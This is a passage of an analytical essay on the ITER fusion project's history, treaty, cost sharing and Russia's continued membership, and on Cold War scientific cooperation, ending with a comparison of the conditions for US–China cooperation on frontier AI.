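The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, before detailed engineering began. Russia took its place, and in July 1992 the four parties signed a six-year agreement on the engineering design, again with equal contributions. They could not agree on one site for the design team, so they divided it among San Diego in the United States, Garching in Germany and Naka in Japan. San Diego handled physics and the overall design, Garching the parts inside the plasma chamber, and Naka the parts outside it, including the magnets. A change to the magnets in Naka could therefore force engineers in Garching, seven or eight time zones away, to change their designs.

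In 1998 the team finished its design for a machine meant to produce 1,500 megawatts of fusion power, but the governments thought it too expensive. The United States withdrew that year. Congress had already cut the domestic fusion budget, and a joint project with Moscow had lost the political importance it had for Reagan. Leaving was easy because the Americans had promised only to help with the design.

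Europe, Japan and Russia continued with a smaller machine that would produce 500 megawatts at about half the cost. They approved the final design in 2001. The construction estimate was €5 billion, according to ITER's *FAQs*, but it left out some labour costs, future price increases and an allowance for unexpected problems.

The United States returned in 2003 after the National Academy of Sciences convened a panel to consider whether it should rejoin. The panel included specialists in fission, particle physics and astrophysics, who had the final say on its main recommendations and strongly endorsed rejoining. ITER's *History* records that China and South Korea also joined in 2003 and India in 2005.

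Congress authorised American membership in 2005, subject to conditions listed in the Congressional Research Service's *ITER* (2025). To protect American industry, it required that American companies make at least a proportionate share of the high-technology components. The United States would not pay for cost overruns on parts made by other members, and it would have full access to the data from ITER's operation.

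### The site dispute

By late 2003 the members had two serious candidates for the site, Cadarache in France and Rokkasho in northern Japan. The host could expect jobs, construction contracts and a leading position in fusion research. The European Union, China and Russia supported Cadarache, while Japan, the United States and South Korea supported Rokkasho, and neither side could outvote the other.

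In Moscow on 28 June 2005, four years after approving the design, the members chose Cadarache as the site. Europe had already agreed to compensate Japan. Japan would provide the project's first director-general and 20 percent of its research staff. Europe would also help pay for fusion facilities in Japan, and the two signed an agreement on this work in 2007. As host, Europe took on by far the largest share of the construction cost.

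### What the treaty requires

Ministers signed the ITER Agreement in Paris on 21 November 2006, exactly 21 years after the Geneva joint statement, and it entered into force in October 2007. The text, published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006), created an international organisation with its own staff and a Council of its members. The staff may not take instructions from any government.

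The Council must be unanimous to appoint the director-general, set the total budget, change the cost shares or admit a member. On most other matters it seeks consensus and, if that fails, takes a vote weighted to reflect each member's contribution. It can move the manufacture of a component from one member to another only if both consent. Each government can therefore veto the decisions that would harm it most. This made the treaty easier to sign but limits what the director-general can do when work goes wrong.

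Members have broad rights to the knowledge the project produces. The organisation must publish its scientific results after a reasonable delay for patent applications. A member owns what it invents for ITER, but it must let the others use the invention free of charge in publicly funded fusion research. It can charge them for using the invention in commercial fusion power, on terms at least as good as those it offers anyone else. Companies have stronger protection for trade secrets they held before working on ITER.

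Article 20 limits members to peaceful uses of whatever they receive or develop through the project, and they may not pass it to outsiders for weapons. But no member has to hand over anything that its own export laws forbid, so each government can decide for itself how far its export controls limit the rights to share knowledge.

Roberts led the Council's working group on export control. The Council sets the policy on peaceful uses and decides unanimously whether to propose that international export control bodies add an item to their lists. Under COCOM, Western governments had decided among themselves what the Soviet Union could buy. In ITER, Russia and China help write the common policy, while the United States keeps its own controls as a backstop.

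The treaty also makes it harder to leave. A member other than the European host can withdraw only after ten years, and it still owes its contribution to construction. Under those terms, the United States could not have left as cheaply as it did in 1998. Britain, however, lost its place because it belonged to ITER through Euratom, which it left when it left the European Union. Britain decided in 2023 not to rejoin Euratom's programme, and ITER generally stopped hiring British citizens and giving British companies new contracts.

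### Paying in components

Europe is responsible for about 45.5 percent of the construction cost, and each of the other six members for about 9.1 percent. Members were to provide 90 percent of their contributions as finished components, buildings and other goods, and the rest in cash. They divided this work into about 140 contracts, called Procurement Arrangements, which set out what each part must do and how the member must manage its production.

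Every member has a Domestic Agency that hires companies to make its parts. The members agreed a value for each part in ITER Units of Account, so that exchange rates and local wages would not affect anyone's share. A member receives that value as credit when it completes the part. If the part costs twice as much as expected, the member pays the difference and its credit stays the same.

ITER (2025) published the totals for the end of 2024 in its annual report. In the last column of this table, the credits are converted to euros at the 2025 rate of €2,132.05 per unit:

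| Member | Cash paid (€ million) | Component credits (thousand units) | Value of credits (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euratom | 2,361 | 657 | 1,401 |
| China | 505 | 190 | 405 |
| India | 496 | 185 | 394 |
| Japan | 441 | 358 | 762 |
| South Korea | 493 | 174 | 371 |
| Russia | 475 | 133 | 284 |
| United States | 581 | 110 | 235 |
| Total | 5,351 | 1,807 | 3,853 |

Members had paid more in cash than they had earned in credit for components, although components were supposed to make up 90 percent of their contributions. Many parts were still unfinished, and members have to pay cash for assembly and for delays at the site.

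The credits are also a poor guide to what members have spent. The Congressional Research Service puts the American contribution from 2007 to 2023 at more than $2.9 billion, adjusted for inflation. That figure is several times the cash and credit in the table, partly because it includes research, design and unfinished hardware.

### One piece of the vacuum vessel

The vacuum vessel is the steel chamber that will contain ITER's plasma. It consists of nine sectors of about 440 tonnes each. Europe was originally to make seven and South Korea two, but Europe later transferred two of its seven to South Korea to save time.

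Europe's Domestic Agency, Fusion for Energy, awarded the contract for its vacuum vessel sectors in 2010 to a group of companies in Italy, which World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026) names as Ansaldo Nucleare, Westinghouse and Walter Tosto. They had to form thick steel into a curved, double-walled shell and weld it without distorting the edges, which must line up with those of the neighbouring sectors. The vessel is a barrier against the release of radioactive material, so the work had to meet French nuclear safety rules.

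Sector 9 reached Cadarache in March 2026 (ICTP-IAEA Fusion Energy School slides, 2026), more than 15 years after the contract. ITER's crew then combined it with a thermal shield and two superconducting magnet coils to form a module more than 16 metres tall. On 25 and 26 November they lowered the module into the pit between two others. The descent took four hours and left as little as 30 millimetres of clearance (Voltgrid News, *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift*, 2026).

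Europe gets a fixed amount of credit for this work, and its companies gain experience of making a reactor vessel. The other members get the use of the vessel, the results of the experiments and rights to the inventions, but not the same practice in bending and welding the steel. According to ITER's *FAQs*, members shared out the most important components so that each could prepare its industry to build a demonstration power plant. Governments competed for the difficult components because a member learns most from the parts it makes itself.

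Dividing the vessel between Europe and South Korea also meant parts from different factories had to fit together. In November 2022 ITER announced that it had found defects in several sectors and in the thermal shield, which protects the cold magnets from heat. Slides by Alain Becoulet of ITER list repairs to sectors from both suppliers. Workers had to machine the sectors' edges again before welding them together. They also replaced corroded cooling pipes on the shield, and ITER ordered at least three new shield sectors in case the repairs failed.

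### What dividing the work cost

ITER's director-general, Pietro Barabaschi, considers the division of work a major reason for the project's cost. In *ITER*, a presentation he gave in Tokyo in January (Barabaschi 2026), he put "organizational complexity and political compromises" first among the causes. He also said that ITER could have been built faster and more cheaply, and his first piece of advice was to "avoid problematic sharing of deliveries".

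ITER's *FAQs* give the growth from four members to seven as one cause of the higher cost, because it created many more places where one member's part has to fit another's. Four members make 6 possible pairs, and seven make

7 × 6 ÷ 2 = 21.

Each additional member brings another agency, another set of suppliers and another government budget, even though not every pair of members makes parts that touch. The risk of delay also grows with each member. If each had a 90 percent chance of delivering on time, independently of the others, the chance of all delivering on time would be 0.9⁴, or 66 percent, with four members and 0.9⁷, or 48 percent, with seven.

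The treaty makes ITER's director-general responsible for the quality of the components, but the Domestic Agencies control most of the contracts. The director-general therefore has less power than an ordinary project manager to put pressure on a slow supplier or replace it. A member whose part is late pays its own extra manufacturing costs, but all the members share the cost of keeping the assembly crew waiting.

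It is hard to say how much of the overrun this caused. After the 2001 estimate, the price of steel doubled and concrete tripled. A 2008 design review added magnet coils, and the pandemic closed factories. The Department of Energy told the Congressional Research Service that a later change to the inner wall's material would add about $1 billion. National projects also run late, as the Soviet T-15 tokamak did.

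The division of work probably made ITER considerably slower and more expensive, as Barabaschi believes. It would have been cheaper for one organisation to buy everything from the best supplier, but governments would then have had to pay for factories in other countries. Congress had ruled that out for the United States, and other members wanted the industrial experience too.

### Schedule and cost in 2026

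ITER has now had four main schedules. The first two are in World Nuclear News' *New schedule agreed for Iter fusion project*, and the later ones come from ITER:

| Schedule | First plasma | Start of deuterium–tritium operation |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2018 | 2026 |
| July 2010 | November 2019 | March 2027 |
| 2016 | December 2025 | 2035 |
| 2024 | 2034 | 2039 |

The first-plasma dates in the 2016 and 2024 plans are not quite comparable. Under the 2016 plan, ITER would have produced a brief, weak plasma and then stopped for years of further assembly. ITER now plans to install more of the machine first, so that serious research can begin as soon as the machine starts operating. It expects to run the magnets at full energy in 2036.

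The project has kept to the new schedule so far. Barabaschi reported that by the end of 2025 it had completed 3 percent more work than planned, and had done €1.15 worth of planned work for each euro spent. These figures compare ITER's progress and spending with the 2024 plan, which already included the earlier delays. Seven of the nine vessel modules were in place by the end of November 2026, and ITER expected to install the last two by early spring 2027.

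ITER gives no single figure for its total cost because, it says, members pay for their parts in different currencies and at different prices. Its *FAQs* cite an older construction estimate of about €13 billion, which assumes all manufacturing took place in Europe, and a €4 billion increase in 2016. The 2024 plan added €5 billion. Together these come to €22 billion, the figure Voltgrid News quotes from the trade publication NucNet.

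The real total is probably much higher. In October 2025 the European Court of Auditors put Europe's contribution alone at €25.8 billion (Feore, 2026, *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global market*). That exceeds the €22 billion estimate for the whole project, so the two figures must cover different costs or use different prices. Dividing €25.8 billion by Europe's 45.5 percent share gives about €57 billion, but this is rough because costs differ between members and Europe's share falls to 34 percent once ITER is operating.

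Money has become a more immediate problem. All seven members, including Russia, attended the June 2026 Council meeting. ITER (2026) then issued a press release that praised the project's progress but did not mention a shortfall. Renouveau & Démocratie's *Staff reductions decided at the ITER Organization (IO) in July 2026* (2026), a letter from a union of EU staff, quotes messages that ITER's managers sent to employees a few days later. According to the letter, the Council had told managers to plan for a shortfall of about €170 million a year, or 20 percent of annual income. They were to cut 6 to 8 percent of staff positions and delay work on about 20 systems. The union opposed the cuts, and its account has no independent confirmation, but it gives precise dates and figures.

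The members will also have to agree to extend the treaty if they are to complete the experiments they are paying for. It runs for 35 years, until October 2042, only three years after deuterium–tritium operation is due to begin. The 2024 changes moved the end of the project from 2042 to 2059, according to Science Business' *Changes in the scope and milestones for ITER have increased legal, technical and financial risks*.

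## What the project did for relations between rivals

Supporters of ITER claim that joint fusion work helped ease the Cold War, and that the project has kept rivals working together through later conflicts. The hope that a joint AI project would improve relations between the United States and China depends on something like the first claim being true. The evidence for the second claim is much better, but a project can continue through a conflict without easing it.

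### Fusion and the end of the Cold War

In its article for the fortieth anniversary of the Geneva summit, ITER described fusion as a perfect "object" for Reagan and Gorbachev to illustrate their determination to reduce tensions. Even if so, the project could have illustrated better relations without helping to cause them. The best evidence that it improved relations would be a record of officials making a concession on arms because the fusion work had led them to trust the other side. Weaker evidence would be faster progress in the arms talks soon after Geneva, or fusion scientists taking part in security negotiations.

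Momentum on arms control had all but disappeared after Geneva, according to the National Security Archive's *Soviet nuclear abolition proposal in January 1986 welcomed by Reagan* (2016). Gorbachev revived the subject on 14 January 1986 with a letter proposing to abolish nuclear weapons by 2000. Soviet military planners had begun work on the idea in the spring of 1985, months before Shevardnadze offered the reactor. They thought the Americans would almost certainly refuse and expected to gain propaganda points, but Gorbachev took the plan more seriously. Reagan replied on 22 February and took up only the proposal to eliminate intermediate-range missiles. Over the following months Soviet negotiators accepted the American position on those missiles and agreed to strict verification, and the two governments signed a treaty eliminating them in 1987.

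Fusion played no part in that sequence. The Geneva agreement also did not soften the officials whom Velikhov remembered as opponents of the reactor. Weinberger called Gorbachev's abolition plan "largely unhelpful and propagandistic", and Perle, by Shultz's account, did not even want the National Security Council to discuss a reply. The arms talks collapsed at Reykjavik that October, while the fusion project moved ahead. Keeping the two subjects apart protected fusion when the talks failed, but it also meant that progress on fusion could do little to help the talks.

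The fusion offer was also weak evidence of good intentions, because it cost the Soviet government so little. A friendly gesture should change a rival's mind only if a hostile government would have been less likely to make it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an American official in 1985 saw a 30 percent chance that Gorbachev sincerely wanted to end the arms race. If a sincere Soviet government had a 90 percent chance of proposing joint fusion research and an insincere one 80 percent, the official's estimate after the proposal should be

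(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 0.33,

which is hardly any change. Letting American instruments near a nuclear test site would have been more informative. If a sincere government had a 50 percent chance of allowing that and an insincere one 10 percent, the estimate should rise to

(0.3 × 0.5) ÷ (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 0.68.

Some officials, including Keyworth, did think an insincere government had reasons to propose the reactor.

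### Apollo–Soyuz

The two countries had already completed a much more visible joint project. Nixon and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, signed a space agreement in May 1972, and on 17 July 1975 an American Apollo spacecraft docked with a Soviet Soyuz in orbit. Engineers had designed a new docking mechanism for the flight. They had also built an airlock, because the Apollo crew breathed pure oxygen at low pressure and the Soyuz crew breathed something closer to ordinary air. The three Americans and two Soviets visited each other's spacecraft over two days and carried out experiments together.

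The flight was a success, but relations got worse. Within months the United States and the Soviet Union were backing opposite sides in Angola's civil war, and in 1979 Soviet forces invaded Afghanistan. A proposed docking between the space shuttle and a Soviet Salyut station never took place. The United States let the space agreement lapse in 1982, and the Soviet government refused to renew it before the Geneva summit. It is hard to name a decision that the flight changed, though relations might have been worse without it.

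The engineering was useful later, when a space shuttle docked with the Russian station Mir in 1995 using a descendant of the Apollo–Soyuz mechanism. By then the Cold War was over, and the two governments wanted to work together again.

### Velikhov and the seismologists

The argument for an indirect effect is stronger. Decades of fusion meetings gave some Soviet scientists long experience of working with Americans, and a few of those scientists had influence at home. Velikhov is the main example. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) describes how he used that influence in arms control. All three authors worked with him. Von Hippel (2013) recalled that in 1983 and 1984 Velikhov's American contacts did not know that he belonged to Gorbachev's brain trust.

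Velikhov had developed high-powered lasers as well as running the fusion programme, so Soviet leaders asked him to help review proposals for missile defence. After Reagan announced SDI in 1983, Velikhov organised a committee of Soviet scientists, which wrote to American scientists to ask whether they still opposed such defences. Frank von Hippel and Jeremy Stone, the chairman and director of the Federation of American Scientists, replied that they wanted the ABM Treaty strengthened. The two groups began visiting each other to discuss arms control.

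One of their subjects was how to verify a ban on underground nuclear tests. The 1963 test ban had not covered underground explosions, partly because the two sides could not agree on how to check for them. American opponents of a wider ban claimed that the Soviets could weaken a test's seismic signal 300-fold by setting off the explosion in a huge cavern. The Soviet government was extremely suspicious of the large number of on-site inspections the Americans wanted.

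Gorbachev halted Soviet tests on 6 August 1985, and Reagan declined to join him. That October, the same month Shevardnadze made his reactor proposal, Velikhov suggested at a conference in Copenhagen that scientists organise their own laboratory to detect nuclear explosions. He said they needed no one's permission, though he eventually got his government's. In May 1986, at a workshop in Moscow, Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, proposed jointly run seismic stations around both countries' test sites. Velikhov sought official approval over a weekend and then signed an agreement with the NRDC's chairman.

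American seismologists arrived in Kazakhstan with their equipment on 9 July 1986 and started setting up three stations around the Semipalatinsk test site. They put the permanent seismometers in boreholes 100 metres deep, away from surface noise. The instruments could record higher frequencies than earthquake researchers normally use, which makes it easier to tell explosions from earthquakes. In a Norwegian recording from September 1979, for example, the main signal between 1.2 and 3.2 hertz is a distant earthquake, but between 3.2 and 5.2 hertz a half-kiloton Soviet test stands out as a tall, narrow peak.

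The teams used chemical explosions to measure how well the rock under the test sites carried seismic waves, because the same explosion produces a stronger signal through some kinds of rock than others. Soviet seismologists were able to go to Nevada two years later. The teams could not show the stations' value on a Soviet nuclear test in 1986, because Gorbachev's moratorium lasted through that year.

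The Soviet hosts let foreign scientists bring their own instruments to Semipalatinsk, as they had with the T-3 tokamak in 1969. The stakes were much higher this time, because the Soviet Union tested its nuclear bombs there.

According to von Hippel and colleagues, this openness dramatically affected the US House of Representatives. In August 1986 the House passed a measure to stop American tests above one kiloton for as long as the Soviet Union did the same. The vote came so soon after the seismologists arrived that it cannot have depended much on their data. Congress had also been under pressure from the movement to freeze nuclear arsenals, which had drawn roughly a million people to a rally in New York in 1982. The stations probably helped by weakening the argument that the Soviet Union would never accept monitoring on its territory. Supporters needed six more years to win enough votes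 in the Senate, and the treaty banning all tests, finished in 1996, is still not in force.

Velikhov arranged other visits of this kind. In 1987 he took three members of Congress and their staff to a radar near Krasnoyarsk that the United States said violated the ABM Treaty. The visitors concluded that it was an early-warning radar, unsuitable for directing a missile defence, but its location still broke the treaty. The Soviet government admitted this two years later and began to demolish the radar. In July 1989 Velikhov borrowed the missile cruiser *Slava* for a day so that Soviet and American scientists could test radiation detectors on a nuclear-armed cruise missile. A helicopter carrying a detector from the Kurchatov Institute picked up neutrons from the warhead from 70 metres away. American negotiators had argued that nobody could tell nuclear from conventional missiles at sea without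 intrusive inspection.

Fusion research was only partly responsible for this. It gave Velikhov scientific standing and practice in dealing with Americans, but the partnerships behind the seismic stations grew out of meetings about arms control, and Cochran was not a fusion scientist. Contacts in other fields could have built similar trust. Physics Today's *The successes and challenges of US-Soviet scientific communication* describes academy exchanges that began in the late 1950s, covered subjects from mathematics to astronomy and survived several diplomatic crises. Velikhov's access to Gorbachev helped both the reactor and the seismic stations, and he was promoting both in the autumn of 1985, so it seems more likely that the two projects shared a cause than that one led to the other.

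### The Joint Verification Experiment

In 1988 the two governments carried out a monitoring project of their own. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States had not ratified it, and the Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit. Part of the dispute was about geology, because American seismologists would overestimate the size of Soviet explosions if they assumed that the rock at Semipalatinsk behaved like the rock in Nevada.

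In the Joint Verification Experiment, each country let the other measure a nuclear explosion at its test site. The first took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and the second at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. The governments planned for each to yield between 100 and 150 kilotons, close enough to the limit to be a realistic test.

The Americans favoured a method called CORRTEX. Technicians lowered an electrical cable into a hole near the one that held the bomb. As the shock wave spread through the rock it crushed the cable, and instruments above ground recorded how quickly the cable shortened. This gave the speed of the shock wave, which indicated the yield. Soviet officials preferred distant seismometers, which did not require foreigners to work so close to a weapon. The experiment let each side compare the two methods on the same explosions.

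The experiment showed that foreign technicians could measure a nuclear test from close by without access to the bomb's design. In June 1990 the two governments signed new verification rules that allowed both methods for larger tests, and the 1974 treaty came into force that December. The link between joint technical work and an arms agreement is far clearer here than anywhere in the history of fusion. Negotiators disagreed about how to measure tests, and the experiment addressed that disagreement directly. The main argument for joint research on verifying limits on AI is that it could do the same.

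Joint research gave negotiators methods they could use once their leaders wanted an agreement. Velikhov (1989), in *Science and Scientists for a Nuclear-Weapon-Free World*, claimed that it was also laying the foundation for the verified elimination of offensive weapons. That was too optimistic, since most of those weapons still exist.

### Russia in ITER since 2022

ITER has a much stronger record of surviving conflict. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the European Union closed several large research programmes to Russia, including Horizon Europe and Euratom's (Andersen, 2026, *Därför fortsätter samarbetet mellan ryska och europeiska forskare*). CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, ended Russia's observer status, but Russia remained a full member of ITER.

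Russian parts kept arriving. On 1 November 2022 a ship left St Petersburg for Marseille with a ring-shaped magnet nine metres wide and weighing 200 tonnes. Expatica's *Despite conflict Russia sends France giant magnet for nuclear fusion project* called ITER one of the last international scientific projects in which Moscow still took part. Atom Media's *Russia Delivers Key Equipment for the ITER International Fusion Reactor*, a press release from the Russian nuclear industry, says that Russia is responsible for 25 systems. Some of the work was still unfinished in 2026, and the schedule for the test facilities comes from Rosatom's *Getting Ready for Tests at ITER*, a newsletter article by the state nuclear company:

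| Russian contribution | Purpose | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Ring magnet PF1 | Shapes and positions the plasma | Shipped in November 2022 |
| Superconductors | Carry current in the magnets | Delivered |
| Gyrotrons | Heat the plasma with microwaves | Four sets delivered |
| Switches, busbars and resistors | Power and protect the magnets | In production |
| Port plug test facilities | Test equipment that will fill openings in the vacuum vessel | One delivered, the second due to ship in early winter 2026, two more due by the end of 2029 |

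The war has made the work harder. During a visit to Russia in October 2024, ITER's director-general, Barabaschi, acknowledged problems with administration and with shipping components but denied that they had affected how the project was carrying out its work, according to AFP's *Fusion project with Russia faces 'rough sea': chief* (2024). Research Professional News' *Moscow "assures us of their full support", says nuclear fusion project* reported that the EU's auditors had suggested Russia's involvement would cause delays and higher costs, which ITER disputed.

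ITER has also formed new ties with Russian institutions. On 4 June 2026 Barabaschi signed an agreement with the Kurchatov Institute to do joint research, exchange information and train young scientists, and the institute gave him an honorary doctorate during the same trip (ITER (2026)). Russia's science minister, Valery Falkov, brought a delegation of 20 to the construction site that July and called the project "a unique space of trust".

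### The argument in Brussels

ITER benefits from a wider gap in the EU's sanctions on Russia. The EU has not sanctioned Russia's nuclear sector as a whole. *Russia's nuclear industry remains the EU's sanctions exception* (de Briant, 2026) attributes this to Europe's dependence on Russian nuclear fuel and uranium enrichment. The EU also exempts certain international research projects in peaceful nuclear energy, according to *The unpeaceful atom* (Lapenko, 2026).

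In May 2025 three members of the European Parliament asked the European Commission what it would do to end Russia's participation in ITER. They complained that the EU's plan to stop depending on Russian energy did not mention fusion (KSE Institute, *International Thermonuclear Experimental Reactor*, 2025). One of them, Teodorescu Måwe, called Russia's membership deeply problematic but accepted that excluding one party would in practice endanger the whole project (*Russia's involvement in ITER*, 2025). Dan Jørgensen, the energy commissioner, answered in July that only Russia could decide to leave. He added that its influence was "minimised", according to a Euractiv summary on Ground News (*EU says it can't kick Russia out of flagship nuclear fusion project*).

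His answer did not settle the matter. When Jørgensen visited ITER on 7 September 2026, he called fusion a key strategic technology and said he wanted the EU to commercialise it first (ITER, *A key strategic technology for Europe*). Two days later, *The Russian exception* (Euronews, 2026) described Europe's continued reliance on Russian expertise as a dilemma for Brussels. The more the Commission treats fusion as a strategic industry, the harder it is to defend relying on Russia for part of it.

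### Why Russia stayed

Russia stayed in ITER after the invasion of Ukraine, but EUROfusion, the consortium that runs Europe's joint fusion programme, applied sanctions to Russian organisations (EUROfusion's *Remembering ITER's Bernard Bigot*). The important differences are ITER's treaty and its dependence on Russian parts. Friendship among physicists and the peaceful purpose of fusion cannot explain why ITER kept Russia, because EUROfusion's scientists work in the same field and many had the same Russian colleagues.

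The treaty does not let members expel one another, and it makes leaving expensive. Anatoly Krasilnikov, who runs Russia's ITER agency, said in TASS's *Nobody can expel Russia from ITER, expert clarifies* that a country that left would even have to help pay to clear the site when the project ends.

The parts Russia supplies are an even stronger tie. Alain Becoulet, ITER's head of science, said in St Petersburg in early December 2026 that nobody else was supplying them, and that the project would stop if the expected deliveries did not come (Век's *Россия обеспечивает более 9% стоимости реактора ИТЭР и поставляет уникальные компоненты* (2026)). He was speaking at a conference organised with the Russian government, so he had reason to be generous to his hosts. Other members could probably make some of these parts, since Japan and Europe also build gyrotrons for ITER and Europe was responsible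 for the other five ring magnets. But a new supplier would need years to design, manufacture and test replacements, and the Council cannot transfer the work without Russia's consent.

The International Space Station has survived the war for a similar reason. Its American section generates most of the electricity and its Russian section provides much of the propulsion, so neither side can easily run the station alone.

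### When dependence becomes a liability

Critics see the same arrangement as a weakness. Lapenko, of the Ukrainian think tank DiXi Group, argues that ITER gives Russia access to advanced technology, some of it with military uses, and that the organisation's legal immunities make sanctions harder to enforce. She points out that Russian institutes working on the reactor also do defence work. RUSI's *Rosatom is a Military Supplier* reports that Rosatom has subsidiaries that conduct nuclear weapons research. Russia has also gained industrial capacity by building a plant in Glazov to make parts for ITER, which can produce 30 tonnes of superconductors a year, according to Harici's *Russia stays in ITER nuclear fusion project despite EU sanctions*.

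Lapenko lists technologies that could help the Russian armed forces but does not identify a weapon that ITER has improved, so the military argument has the same gap as in 1985. Her comparison with CERN is more useful. She acknowledges that CERN has different rules, but argues that its break with Russian institutions shows what political will can achieve. But CERN could act more easily because Russia was only an observer there, while ITER was still waiting for Russian hardware to finish its reactor.

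Her argument about dependence is the strongest. Russia provides about an eleventh of the reactor but could delay all of it by withholding a component. Europe's share is five times larger, so it would lose far more from a stoppage. Russia does not appear to have used this leverage, and using it would mean losing its own investment and one of its few remaining scientific partnerships with the West. But European governments have to consider that Russia might use it whenever they discuss new sanctions. Russia's membership also did not stop it from invading Ukraine.

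ITER's founders could have reduced the risk by paying for second suppliers of the most important parts or including an expulsion clause. Second suppliers would have raised the cost and made each country's industrial experience less exclusive. An expulsion clause would have let the other members remove Russia in 2022, but every member would also have risked removal in a later dispute, so governments would have had less reason to commit billions of euros to a machine that takes decades to build.

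## How frontier AI compares with fusion in 1985

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The United States and China build the leading ones. Like the United States and the Soviet Union in 1985, they are rivals that might still gain from working together. Seven conditions made it easier for Washington and Moscow to share fusion research. As of late 2026, frontier AI fails five of them and partly meets the other two.

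| Condition | Magnetic fusion in 1985 | Frontier AI in late 2026 | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from weapons | Plasma research did not lead to a better bomb, though some components had military uses | Models find weaknesses in cryptography and help attackers break into networks | No |
| Distance from deployment | Decades from a power plant | On sale around the world | No |
| Cost too high for one party | The next machine would have strained or exceeded the US fusion budget | Private investors already pay | No |
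| Parity | Equal in physics, with the Soviet Union behind in engineering | China about seven months behind, with restricted access to advanced chips | Partly |
| Existing scientific contact | A joint committee, regular visits and the INTOR workshop | Many joint papers, but little contact between governments | Partly |
| Government ownership | Governments ran nearly all the research | Private companies own the leading models | No |
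| Separability | Each side could share plasma physics and keep the rest | One model does both civil and military work | No |

### Codes and cyberattacks

Turning tokamak results into a military advantage would have taken a great deal of further work, but some AI results now require very little.

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI, one of its main competitors. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods. According to the statement, the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which use different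 mathematics. But both companies now plan to switch to those standards in the first half of 2027, rather than in several years' time.

A government that could read a rival's encrypted messages would have a military advantage. Someone would still have to turn the mathematical weakness into a practical attack, and outsiders cannot tell how hard that would be because the companies did not name the affected algorithms. Even so, the companies kept their findings secret, whereas governments had declassified fusion research in 1958.

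AI-assisted attacks on computer networks are already common enough to prompt official warnings. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) reported that attackers were using AI agents to automate several stages of a break-in, from scouting a network to extracting its data, and that such campaigns had hit several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide since at least October. Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) reported that the US cybersecurity agency had also responded to "numerous" attacks that used automated AI tools against infrastructure and federal, state and local government bodies. The FBI did not identify the attackers, who may be ordinary criminals, but a military hacking unit could use the same methods.

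Armed forces also buy frontier AI directly. In the summer of 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The INTOR fusion workshop had no defence ministries as customers in 1985.

### A product already on sale

When Reagan and Gorbachev endorsed fusion research, forecasts put a commercial reactor at least three decades away, but AI companies already have customers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced in October 2025 that more than 800 million people used ChatGPT every week, and said a month later that the company would end the year with annualised revenue above $20 billion. Both figures are more than a year old and are now too low.

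The National Research Council committee thought countries might stop sharing fusion research as fusion neared commercial use. By that reasoning, the United States and China should already have stopped sharing frontier AI research, because its developers compete for the same customers.

Cost also gives the United States and China less reason to cooperate on AI than it gave the countries behind ITER. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) cites ITER as an example of rivals pooling resources for something too expensive for any one of them. American AI companies have found the money without a foreign partner. Private AI investment in the United States reached $285.9 billion, according to Caixin Global's (2026) report on Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, more than ten times the €22 billion estimate for building ITER.

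The payoff example for fusion shows how much this changes the decision. The leader should share when

C/2 > (p − ½) × M × d.

AI is already on the market, so the discount factor d is about 1. Suppose the next generation of data centres costs $100 billion (C) and the leader has a 60 percent chance of winning alone (p). Sharing would save the leader $50 billion but give up an advantage worth a tenth of the prize (M), so the leader should share only if the prize is worth less than $500 billion. At the rate in the Stanford report, American investors would spend more than $500 billion in two years, so they probably expect a larger prize.

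This could change if the next generation of models became too expensive for private investors. Governments might then have to choose between a joint project and no project, as they did with fusion. But a shortage of money would affect China differently, because its companies face limits on the chips they can buy, however much they can spend.

### How far behind China is

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into an index of model capability. Every model at the frontier of that index since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

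Other figures make the two countries look closer. The Stanford report put the performance gap between their best models at 2.7 percent, according to Caixin Global. In October 2026, *China narrowing AI gap with US*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at about 3 percent and called it the lowest on record. The two claims cannot both be right if they used the same measure, because the Stanford figure was lower and came six months earlier.

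A small percentage lead can also understate real differences between models. Many AI rankings use chess-style ratings based on which of two answers people prefer. Near 1,500 points, a 3 percent lead is 45 points, which means people would prefer the stronger model's answer about 56 percent of the time. They might barely notice the difference in conversation, but the stronger model could still be far better at a difficult technical task.

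Hacking is one of those tasks. In July 2026 the British and American governments' AI testing institutes examined Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which a model must turn a known software flaw into a complete working attack. K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

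Only days earlier, Shen (2026) reported in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* that analysts thought K3 could narrow the overall gap to "weeks". But by late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a gap of up to nine months. He cited export controls and a crackdown on distillation, in which developers train a model on a stronger model's answers.

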